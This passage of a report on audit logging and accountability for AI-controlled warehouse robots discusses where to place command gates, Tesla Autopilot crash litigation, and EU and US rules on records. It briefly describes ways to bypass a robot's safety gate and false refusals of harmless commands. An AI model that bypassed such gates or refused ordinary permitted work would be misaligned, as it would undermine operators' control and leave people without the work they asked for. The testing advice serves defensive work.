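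The developer then deliberately caused failures. After a simulated power cut, the new session correctly referenced the last link of the old one. When the developer killed the recorder early, the file was empty and Quaill reported it as unreadable. Killing and restarting the extra program exposed a bug: Quaill mistook the gap for inserted messages. Getting this far took five rounds of testing, and each found a bug that tests on the developer's own computer had missed.

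In the crate case, Quaill could help to rule out a worker with a hand-held controller, but it wouldn't identify the model, because "autonomy" covers every model. By the end of the thread, Quaill's developer was still asking for a recording of a real human takeover on a real robot.

### Where to put the gate

JakPot42 asked the forum whether to build the gate as a separate ROS program or inside ros2_control, the framework that connects ROS 2 to a robot's motors. On a mobile robot, a separate program would receive the planner's speed commands on one channel, check them and send them to the motor driver on another. This is easy to add because the planner and controllers don't change, but any other program that sends commands straight to the driver bypasses the gate.

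A gate in the hardware interface, the last piece of software before the motors, is much harder to avoid. Altunbulak recommended starting with the separate program so that people would try it, then moving to the hardware interface for the guarantee. The record format should be the same in both places.

The robot-md tests suggest another option, keeping the gate separate but having the operating system give only that program access to the arm's serial port. With this restriction in place, Bob's computer refused all ten attempts to bypass the gateway. Someone with administrator rights could still change the setting, or the arm could be plugged into another computer by someone with physical access to it.

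By the time a command reaches an arm's hardware interface, it may be only a set of joint positions, with no mention of the crate, the supervisor or the 0.87. The integrator could therefore use both places: a separate program would check the whole step and issue a permission that lasts a few seconds, and the hardware interface would not move the joints without it. This would also stop the arm if the permission ran out halfway, much as the excavator monitor of Heydari Shahna and colleagues did.

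### Refusals of harmless commands

A gate that stops every attack can still fail if staff switch it off, and one developer in Tushar's thread warned that this is what usually happens. The developer said that nobody measures how often the gate refuses harmless actions, so the operator finds out during a demonstration and disables it.

That developer's gate had refused something in 5 of 100 harmless episodes, and all five were on the same two of ten tasks. If refusals fell on the tasks at random, there would be about a 1.4 per cent chance that all five fell on two or fewer tasks. The developer concluded that the gate's limits were in the wrong place, a problem that tests using only attacks would not have revealed. That conclusion seems right, although the post doesn't describe the robot, the tasks or the gate.

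It also matters whether the rate is per command or per job. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls, which sounds low. If each call has an independent chance f of a false refusal, the chance that a job with k calls runs into at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

That is 7 per cent for a supervisor's order with six steps and 45 per cent for a job with 50 calls, and few warehouses would tolerate the higher figure for long.

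The developer advised recording the confidence gate's decisions before letting it block anything. An integrator could run the gate this way for a few weeks and count how many successful crate moves it would have refused at a threshold of 0.85. The outcomes from those weeks would also help calibrate the confidence scores.

### Tests by a tool's own developers

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people testing their own tools. Such tests can prove that something is possible, as when Merry's gateway detected an altered command and ROS 2's recorder preserved the bytes that Quaill needed. The tests are much weaker evidence of how often a tool will fail, because its developers choose the attacks and can keep fixing the tool until it passes. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test, but Nian and colleagues had picked them, and they say their case needs replication by others.

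Developers have little reason to invent unflattering results, so those results deserve more trust than flattering ones. The brick beside the bowl, Quaill's five rounds of bugs and the refusals on two tasks are all more informative than another perfect score.

robot-md publishes its software versions, the seed for its random poses and commands for checking its certificates, so outsiders can repeat some of the work. The commands query a registry that Merry also runs, so they confirm only that the registry issued a certificate. To check that the arm moved, somebody with another SO-ARM101 would have to run the test again.

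An integrator considering any of these tools should have an outsider attack it on the warehouse's own robot arm, with nobody nearby. The outsider could cut the power after the action is recorded but before the arm moves, or send a command straight to the motors. The most useful test, which none of these developers reports having tried, would be to replace the movement model without telling anyone and see whether the records change.

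## Accident investigations and lawsuits in which machine records mattered

In a real accident, the people who built the recorder don't choose the test conditions, and the people reading its records may be suing each other. Crashes of cars with driver assistance are a useful comparison for the crate, because a person and software both command the same machine and someone has to work out afterwards whose command counted. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Miami jury awarded $243 million in August 2025 over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. The court papers describe in some detail what the car recorded and how the plaintiffs obtained it.

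### The last minute on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash that followed, mostly from facts both sides accepted. Autopilot's cruise control keeps to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 mph (100 km/h) while Autopilot kept steering. McGee dropped a phone and reached down for it. The car ran through the junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

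The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It gave no audible warning of them and never applied its emergency brakes.

| Time before impact | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 66.1 s | Display warns that cruise control will not brake | Agreed |
| At least 3.8 s | Radar detects the Tahoe from over 350 feet (107 m) away | Plaintiffs' claim; time calculated for a steady 62 mph |
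| 1.65 s | Autopilot shuts off with a visual alert, giving no reason | Agreed |

Even the agreed fact that McGee received no further alerts after the first is hard to reconcile with the alert at 1.65 seconds.

A car travelling at speed v that brakes with deceleration a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 62 mph (27.7 metres a second) and 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 48 metres. By the plaintiffs' figure, the car had more than twice that distance when its radar detected the Tahoe. When Autopilot shut off, it had about 46 metres, so even instant full braking would not quite have stopped it in time.

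The time of detection therefore matters much more than the time of the shutdown, but detection doesn't prove that the car should have braked. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that the Tahoe was parked well off the road and that no car in 2019 braked automatically for objects outside its lane.

The two sides also disagreed about whether pressing the pedal had switched off Autopilot's control of speed and its emergency braking. They accepted that McGee had pressed the pedal no more than 20 per cent of the way and that Autopilot was still on to some degree. A log entry reading only "Autopilot on" would have been accurate but wouldn't have settled the argument. The record needed separate entries for steering, speed and braking. Similarly, if a model sets a warehouse arm's route while a worker controls its speed by hand, the record needs separate entries for route and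 speed.

### The file on Tesla's servers

After a crash, the car's computer saves its data in a "snapshot" and sends it to Tesla, which can turn it into a video of what the car was detecting and commanding. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what happened to the snapshot from this crash. The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data and the video in May 2023. Tesla found the front camera's footage and a diagnostic log, but no snapshot. It had searched its indexes for the computer's ID number and the trip number, found neither, and concluded that the car had never sent the file.

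The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers. The plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024, and their experts recovered the whole snapshot, along with evidence that it had reached Tesla after the crash. FlowingData (2025) quotes a *Washington Post* account that a hacker known as greentheonly found the data, marked for deletion, within minutes of opening a copy of the computer's memory. Deleting a file usually marks its space as free, so the contents survive until they are overwritten. The hacker, who did not testify, also made a video from the data. According to PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit*, it shows Autopilot plotting a path straight through the Tahoe.

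Electrek (2025), working from the trial transcripts, reports that the car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes, received an acknowledgement and then deleted its own copy. Electrek treats the deletion as part of a cover-up, though it could also have been an ordinary way to save space. Either way, the company most likely to face a lawsuit then had the only easily accessible copy.

The plaintiffs said that somebody had tried to delete the snapshot from the servers, that Tesla had persuaded a police investigator not to ask for it, and that Tesla had later tried to overwrite the copy in the car. Tesla admitted that it had always had the data but said it had made a reasonable mistake, or at worst a negligent one. In April 2025 Judge Beth Bloom found negligence and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of getting and analysing the data. She was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately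 withheld or destroyed anything, and refused to decide the case against it as a punishment. The standard of proof for bad faith is very high, so her ruling does not exclude the possibility of a cover-up.

Hash chains and signatures would have done little to prevent this failure, because an intact file can still be impossible to find. The plaintiffs got the data because the police had kept the hardware for five years. If the car had also shown the police an upload receipt with the file's digest, the plaintiffs could have named the exact file in 2023. After an accident with the crate, somebody other than the integrator should copy the arm's memory before anyone restarts the arm.

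### What the jury had to weigh

McGee's share of the blame hardly depended on machine records. Shortly after the crash, McGee told the emergency operator about the phone and said, "I was looking down". The jury assigned 67 per cent of the responsibility to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the main arguments for a design defect were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep them attentive. The owner's manual reserved automatic steering for highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on Card Sound Road, which is neither. In robotics terms, the limit on the system's authority was written in a document, but no enforcement point applied it.

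The car had also recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving by McGee in three months. McGee often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the final drive, the car had already issued one strikeout and five audible warnings. These earlier entries are more relevant to the argument about attentiveness than the record of the last five seconds.

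Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash by speeding with a foot on the accelerator and both eyes off the road. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that disabling Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped McGee from accelerating. Their concession is a serious problem for the argument about where Autopilot should work, but it doesn't rebut the claim that Autopilot had encouraged McGee to stop watching.

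A record of the model's identity would probably have changed nothing, since none of these arguments depended on which version of Autopilot was running. A record of confidence might have helped with the argument about braking, because one of the plaintiffs' experts never stated conclusively that the emergency brakes should have come on. If the software had given the Tahoe a low probability of being a real obstacle, the fault would lie in its perception. If it had given a probability near 100% and still not braked, the cause would more likely be Tesla's decision about which objects the car should brake for.

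Only the jurors know which facts were decisive. Bloom ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages, but let the plaintiffs argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla says this tainted the whole trial, and points to a press interview in which Mary Cummings, the plaintiffs' expert, attributed the $200 million in punitive damages to a cover-up. Cummings wasn't on the jury, so her view is weak evidence of its reasons. Still, it is plausible that failing to produce the file harmed Tesla more than the file itself did.

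Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports. Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla that month, lists the appeal as pending.

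### Official investigations

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and hit a house at more than 70 mph, killing a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, published its preliminary findings a month later. Its *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) confirms that the driver had engaged the software, but data from the car indicate that the driver then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent.

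The driver's statement and the data are compatible, because a system can be on while somebody overrides it. The key question was whose command set the speed, and the model's name or confidence would not have helped answer it. The local news site Covering Katy describes the findings as independent corroboration of an account Tesla had released four days after the crash. The NTSB read the data independently, but the data came from equipment that Tesla designed. That equipment recorded the position of a pedal, not of the driver's foot, so a second sensor or a camera would make the finding stronger.

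Records of braking may not explain the software's part in a crash. The NTSB (2026) investigated two fatal crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free driving system, ran into stationary vehicles. The data showed no braking or steering by the driver or the system in the moments before each crash. The software may have missed the vehicles, or it may have detected them and done nothing. A log of detections with confidence figures could show which happened, though it wouldn't have changed the NTSB's main finding about one of the drivers, which was that alcohol caused the driver's failure to respond. The NTSB also identified the lack of federal rules on data recording as a separate safety problem, and has asked for crash recording to become compulsory.

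An older NTSB investigation had such a log, from an Uber test car that killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then kept changing her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each change, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It did not detect an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, and Uber had programmed it to then wait one second before braking in case of a false alarm. The safety driver took the wheel about 0.02 seconds before impact.

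The changes of label in that sequence were the useful evidence. A single confidence figure could have been misleading, because the software might have assigned high confidence to each label in turn. For the crate, this is a reason to keep the model's successive outputs as well as the 0.87 that went with the final command.

### Crashes that never reach a verdict

These cases can't show how often machine records settle responsibility. After a death, federal investigators get involved, and lawyers will pay experts to recover a deleted file. Neither usually happens when someone bruises a foot in a warehouse, so after a minor accident the integrator's own version of the log may be the only one anybody reads.

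Settlements distort the sample further. In September 2026 Tesla settled a case about a Model S that had hit a fire engine in California in 2023 with Autopilot on, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The terms are confidential. If companies tend to settle when their records look bad, the records in cases that reach a jury will be more favourable to manufacturers than records overall, and outsiders cannot measure the effect.

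All these cars also had somebody in the driver's seat whose job was to watch the road. The warehouse arm may have nobody watching it at 14:32:07, in which case more of the dispute over responsibility would fall on the integrator.

### The recorder in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, already requires some cars to have a recorder of whether the driver or the system is in control before they can be approved. It applies to systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver stop watching the road until the car signals the driver to take over. It does not cover Autopilot and BlueCruise, because they need the driver's constant attention.

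The recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre. It also makes one when the system limits the driver's inputs, begins to stop the car because the driver hasn't responded, has a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry gives the type of event, the reason for it, if any, the date, and the time to within a second. Investigators must also be able to tell which software version was present at the time.

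When the car's memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The regulation doesn't set a fixed number of days for keeping an entry, but its guide figure is room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of driving. The data must survive a serious crash, remain readable without the car's main power supply and be protected against tampering.

The list does not include confidence, probably because the recorder has a narrow purpose. Courts and police need to know whether the person or the system was driving. "On", "off" and "takeover requested" mean the same in every make of car, but a confidence figure does not. One manufacturer's 0.87 might refer to a lane marking and another's to an obstacle, and neither would help to decide who was supposed to be steering. Quaill applies much the same idea to robots.

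A recorder like this would have improved the evidence in *Benavides* in one respect, because it stores reasons and Autopilot gave none for shutting off. But its one-second accuracy is rather coarse for a shutdown that came 1.65 seconds before impact. The recorder also wouldn't have shown that the car had detected the Tahoe.

### The ethical black box

In 2017 Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist in Oxford, proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously store what the robot sensed, what it decided and the commands it sent to its motors, so that the record could also be used to explain why the robot had acted.

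The researchers planned to test their recorder in mock accidents, with volunteers playing the injured person, the witnesses and the investigators. In one scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed on the floor while her assistance robot wanders about aimlessly. The robot should have called for help but didn't, and bruises on her legs suggest that it ran into her. The recorder might show whether the robot detected the fall and whether it hit her before or after she fell. The investigators would have to ask people about the rest, such as whether somebody had switched off the alarm. In 2022 the group published a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots.

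When the proposal was written, many robots followed rules that a programmer had written, so a log could record the rule behind a decision. The movement model in the warehouse has no such rule to record, so the nearest equivalent is to keep what an expert would need to run the model again.

Mock accidents have an advantage over real ones because the organisers know the true cause and can check whether the investigators found it. To test whether the model's name, the grant of authority and the 0.87 confidence score change a finding, they could give one team the crate's full record and another team the same record without those fields. A lawsuit can't make that comparison. But the volunteers would have no money at stake and no reason to deliberately lose a file, so the test would probably make the records look more useful than they would be in court.

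## What law and safety standards require the record to show

The law requires less in the crate's record than RCAN's documents suggest. The European Union has the most detailed rules, but it has postponed some of them and others start in 2027. None of the EU rules mentions a confidence score or a hash chain.

### Dates and retention periods

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies its heaviest duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

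The RCAN Working Group's brief gives August 2026 as the date the logging duty takes effect because it was written in March, before the EU amendment. Sharif's current *Agent Audit Trail* gives the same month, although it came out on 19 August, nearly four weeks after the EU published the amendment.

| Rule | Applies from | Who must keep records | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | Seller and user of the system, for the logs each controls | Six months |
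| Equivalent rules for high-risk AI in machines | By 2 August 2028 | Manufacturer, under rules the Commission must adopt | Should reflect the AI Act's |
| Machinery Regulation, safety software versions and interventions | 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer must build in the log | Five years after each upload |
| Machinery Regulation, safety decisions of self-evolving systems | 20 January 2027 | Manufacturer must build in the log | One year |
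| Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Nobody, but courts can order disclosure | None; injured people usually have three years to sue |

The crate command in the sample record is dated 4 June 2026, before any of these rules applied. To see what they would change, suppose the integrator puts a new arm into service in spring 2027.

### What the AI Act's logs are for

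The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which puts an AI system on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. In the warehouse, the integrator would probably be the provider and the warehouse owner the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The log must cover events that help people spot risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and monitor its operation at the deployer's site. Only remote biometric identification has a list of compulsory fields, including who verified each match. For other high-risk systems, the provider decides what to record.

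The RCAN brief argues that Article 12 implicitly requires records to identify the model. This reading is reasonable because replacing a model can be a substantial modification, and a log that gives every version the same name would hide the change. The case for requiring confidence to be recorded is weaker, because the brief ties confidence gates to Article 9, on risk management, which leaves the choice of measures to the provider.

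Sharif's draft wrongly describes Article 12(2) as requiring logs to follow recognised standards or common specifications. Similar wording appeared in the Commission's 2021 proposal but is not in the final Act.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The brief says RCAN's human approval gate "directly implements" this. An approval gate is one way to do it, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve individual outputs, except in biometric identification. The system must also help its overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. With an approval gate, a supervisor who has thirty seconds to answer a WhatsApp message may well approve whatever the model proposes.

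Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider to keep logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to keep them too. Each must keep only the logs under its control, for at least six months (the brief wrongly places this minimum in Article 12). If the planning model runs on its supplier's servers, the most informative log may be outside both parties' control. The provider must also explain to the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*.

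### Whether these articles reach a warehouse arm

The rules for high-risk AI probably don't apply to the robot's movement model. AI in a product is high-risk only if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product also needs an outside health and safety assessment. The July amendment excludes AI that serves only efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger people. The movement model arguably counts as a safety component, because a crate it drops can break someone's foot.

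The outside assessment is the harder condition to meet. For machine learning, the Machinery Regulation requires one when a system with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. A model performs a safety function if it decides when the arm should slow down for a person, but not if it only moves crates while a light curtain and a speed limit protect people.

Since the amendment, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 no longer apply directly to machinery, even when it contains a high-risk model. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, which is true of the manufacturer's duties. But Article 26 isn't among the provisions that the Commission must match, so the warehouse owner's duties to keep logs and to tell workers about the system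 would lapse unless another law imposed them.

Article 73, one of the provisions to be matched, requires the provider to report serious incidents. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect the investigation before telling the authorities. For a robot arm that learns overnight, this would mean switching off the next update after an accident.

The planner could still fall under the AI Act's listed employment uses if it also assigned jobs to warehouse staff according to their individual behaviour, or monitored their performance. Articles 12 and 26 would then apply directly from December 2027.

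### The Machinery Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006. It applies to most new machines, with exceptions such as weapons and machines built for temporary use in research laboratories. An integrator who combines an arm, a gripper and software into a working cell is normally its manufacturer. Someone who adds an AI model to an old arm can also become its manufacturer, if the change creates a hazard that the original maker hadn't planned for and that calls for new guards.

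The regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to make that information available at all times. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring a record of the model's version, but it covers the movement model only if the arm needs that model to operate safely.

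A separate rule requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the decisions of any software that performs a safety function. The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether a model with fixed weights counts. Either way, the rule wouldn't cover the crate command if the model had no safety function.

The integrator therefore has to choose how to describe the confidence gate. If it presents the 0.85 threshold as protection for people, the gate looks like a safety function. The gate then needs the reliability of one, its decisions may need recording, and an outside body may have to assess it. If the integrator says the gate only prevents wasted moves, most of those duties no longer apply, but it can no longer argue in court that the gate made the arm safe. The second description is usually the honest one, because confidence scores predict failure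 poorly on unfamiliar tasks.

Both retention rules in the regulation exist "exclusively" to prove conformity when a national authority makes a request and gives reasons for it. They give an injured worker no right to see the data. It remains unsettled how a court would reconcile that limit with an order to disclose the same data in a lawsuit.

### RCAN's watermark and Article 50

RCAN claims that its watermark, a short code attached to each AI-generated command, satisfies Article 50(2) of the AI Act. That rule requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect its origin. It applies from 2 August 2026, but providers of systems marketed before then have until 2 December 2026 to comply.

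A command to move an arm doesn't fit well into any of those four categories. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* also excludes short sequences of numbers or letters, and output that passes only between machines without exposure to people. The 14:32:07 command, sent from the movement model's software to the enforcement point, fits the second exclusion almost exactly. Article 50 therefore probably doesn't require RCAN's watermark for robot commands.

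The watermark doesn't help where the requirement does apply. If the planner writes the supervisor an explanation of why it chose this crate, the requirement covers that explanation because it is text for a human reader. William Fry's *AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* makes the same distinction for programming, where source code is exempt but a separate explanation from the same system is not. RCAN's token is in the command and its log entry, so the explanation would carry no mark. The Commission also expects marks to be robust, but anyone who copies a command can delete the token.

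Another part of Article 50 may affect the approval request because it requires an AI system that deals directly with people to make clear that it is an AI, unless this is obvious. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the Commission's guidelines also call for agents to identify the person they act for, and to make these disclosures at key steps such as authorisation. If the planner itself writes to the supervisor for permission, its message should probably name the principal. The RCAN brief requires the PENDING_AUTH message to include the requesting principal, but section 16 does not list the principal among the message's required contents.

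### ISO 10218-1 and IEC 62443

ISO 10218-1:2025 is the international safety standard for industrial robots, and its companion, ISO 10218-2, covers the cells that integrators build from them. The 2025 edition added requirements for cybersecurity where it affects safety. According to the RCAN brief, these requirements cover access control, software integrity and audit logs, but the standard contains nothing on model identity, confidence gates or approval of AI decisions. The brief doesn't quote the standard, and ISO charges for the text, so most readers can't check these claims.

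The claim is plausible, but "gap" is a loaded word for it. A robot safety standard aims to keep people safe whatever program is sending the commands. A protective stop has to work whether the order came from an engineer's script, a language model or an intruder, and naming the model in a log doesn't make the stop safer. The brief identifies missing evidence for investigators, and there is a good case for a standard on that, though it need not be a robot safety standard. Sharif maps the *Agent Audit Trail* to two documents written specifically for AI, ISO/IEC 24970 on logging and the draft European standard prEN 18229-1. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also list traceable identity and auditability among ten principles for managing AI agents in the latest Singapore Consensus on AI safety research.

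IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. Part 3-3 requires a system to log events such as access, errors and configuration changes. Each entry must include a time, source, category, type, identifier and result. The source can be a device, a human account or a software process.

The standard has four security levels, based on how capable an attacker the site expects. From level 2, the system must protect its logs against unauthorised changes. At level 3, it must also be able to establish whether a given person took a given action. At level 4, it must be able to establish this for software too, and must keep its logs on write-once storage.

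IEC 62443 has no field for an AI model, but it would record a change to the 0.85 threshold, which is a configuration change, and the account that made it. RCAN's entry leaves out these facts or handles them badly. An integrator could get a good part of the record it needs by asking for level 3 and adding the model's version and weight digest. Neither standard is compulsory by itself, so a customer who wants either should put it in the contract.

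### Disclosure in an EU liability claim

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, may give integrators their strongest reason to keep a log, although it doesn't require one. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, and it counts software as a product, so the model's supplier could be liable alongside the integrator. The directive covers a worker's broken foot, but it excludes damage to property used only for business, such as a warehouse's crates.

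The worker still has to prove a defect, the injury and the link between them. However, once the worker has shown enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also demand the evidence in a form people can understand, so handing over ten million joint positions might not be enough.

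The court must presume that the arm was defective in any of these situations:

- The integrator fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
- The arm breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. According to the directive's recitals, this includes a product without the logging functions that the law requires.
- The arm obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively hard to prove and the worker shows that they are likely. The integrator can rebut any of these presumptions, but it will need good records to do so.

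The first presumption doesn't depend on motive. In *Benavides*, the judge refused to rule against Tesla as a penalty for negligently failing to produce the crash data. Under the directive, a similar failure to obey a disclosure order could have shifted the burden of proof to Tesla, even if the failure was an honest mistake.

Recording as little as possible to limit what can be disclosed is risky for an integrator. Where the Machinery Regulation requires a log, its absence can lead to a presumption of defect. Even where no log is required, a worker bringing a claim over an AI system with no records has an unusually good argument that proof is excessively difficult, and the integrator has no records to use in response.

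### Machine records in American courts

A party offering a record in a US federal court must first authenticate it under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, with enough evidence for a jury to find that the record is what the party claims. For machine output, Rule 901(b)(9) lets the party do this by describing the system and showing that it produces accurate results. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify such a record in writing, or use a digest to certify that a copy matches the original file. A matching digest authenticates the copy but doesn't show that a confidence score recorded in it, such as 0.87, is correct.

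*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* criticises the rule's wording for confusing whether a record is genuine with whether it is reliable. But a memo to the rules committee warned that abolishing the rule could have unintended effects on simple machine records, which would include most of the arm's log.

A proposed Rule 707 would address reliability separately. As worded in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, it would cover machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert but that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method, reliably applied. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt.

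The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Department of Justice dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. After six months of public comment, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance it, so judges still have to work with the existing rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference on the draft for autumn 2026. The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant.

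The proof required for the crate's 0.87 in court would depend on what the integrator uses it to show. If the integrator offers it to show what number the gate received, it is an ordinary machine record, and a technician could explain how the software stored it. If the integrator offers it as evidence that the move had an 87 per cent chance of success, it resembles an expert's opinion. The other side would then ask for the calibration data, and an expert would probably have to defend them even without Rule 707.

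### What to keep and what to ask for

Six months is far too short a time to keep records that may be needed in a lawsuit. The *Benavides* plaintiffs began asking for the crash data four years after the crash. Under the new directive, an injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable. They must also sue within ten years of the product's sale, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear.

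Saving storage space is a weak reason to delete command records early. At the 3.1 GB a day worked out earlier, three years of records come to about 3.4 terabytes, which would fit on one ordinary disk. Camera images take much more space, so the integrator could delete them after a few weeks, except those from the hours around an accident, a near miss or an emergency stop. In the United States, the integrator must stop routine deletion of relevant records as soon as it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit.

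For the crate, the integrator should keep the command record, the supervisor's grant, the site's rules with the 0.85 threshold, the calibration results, the weight file and conversion settings, and the controller's log. It should also keep proof of what it told the warehouse owner about the arm's limits.

Some of the evidence belongs to other firms, so the integrator has to secure it by contract. Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and the July amendment added fines for breaking that rule. But the Commission doesn't have to write an equivalent rule for machinery, so a robot integrator may have to negotiate without one.

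The integrator should ask the model's supplier to state the exact model version in every reply, give notice before any change, and sign its replies if it offers that. The supplier should also agree to keep its request logs for as long as the integrator keeps its own, freeze them when told of an accident, and keep retired versions available for testing. The robot's maker should promise a readable export of the controller's log, a history of its software and safety settings, and help with copying the arm's memory before anyone restarts it. A contract can't reduce what the integrator owes the injured worker, but it can determine who bears the cost afterwards, and good records of each component's part in the move would help to settle that.

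These records can also be used against the integrator. The log may show that the software rejected the command at a confidence of 0.79, then queried the model repeatedly until it returned 0.87. The calibration file may show that such moves succeeded only 78 per cent of the time and that nobody raised the threshold. A lawyer would use either to argue that the integrator knew of the risk. The sensible response is to review the records regularly and act on them, since a log that the integrator collects but never reads is the most damaging.

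### Names, prompts and camera images

The supervisor's email address in the "principal" field, the supervisor's spoken instructions and any image of a recognisable worker are all personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The integrator and the warehouse owner need a lawful reason to store these data, must collect no more than they need, and can't keep them indefinitely. A worker can ask for deletion, but a firm can refuse if it needs the data for a legal claim or has a legal duty to keep them. After an injury, a firm has a strong basis for keeping images from that afternoon, but the possibility of being sued one day is a weak basis for storing every worker's image for ten years.

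Sharif's format handles some of this well. It recommends a pseudonym or a role in place of an operator's name, and digests in place of prompts. If a site has to erase an entry's content, a marker called a tombstone replaces it and preserves the chain. But a digest of a name gives little protection. If the warehouse has 40 supervisors, anyone with the staff list can compute 40 digests and find the match. Giving each supervisor a random number and keeping the names in a separate, restricted file works better. The site can later delete a name from that file without changing the log.

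An investigator can't recover the supervisor's words from digests, so the site could instead encrypt the prompts and camera images, store the keys separately from the log, and destroy each key when its retention period ends.

RCAN's public lookup page is harder to defend, because it gives anyone with a watermark token the log entry, which includes the principal. Every command carries its token, so a contractor who had recorded the arm's network traffic could work out which supervisors were on duty, when, and what each told the robot to do. The page could instead confirm only that a token is genuine, and the site could release the entry to the people entitled to see it.
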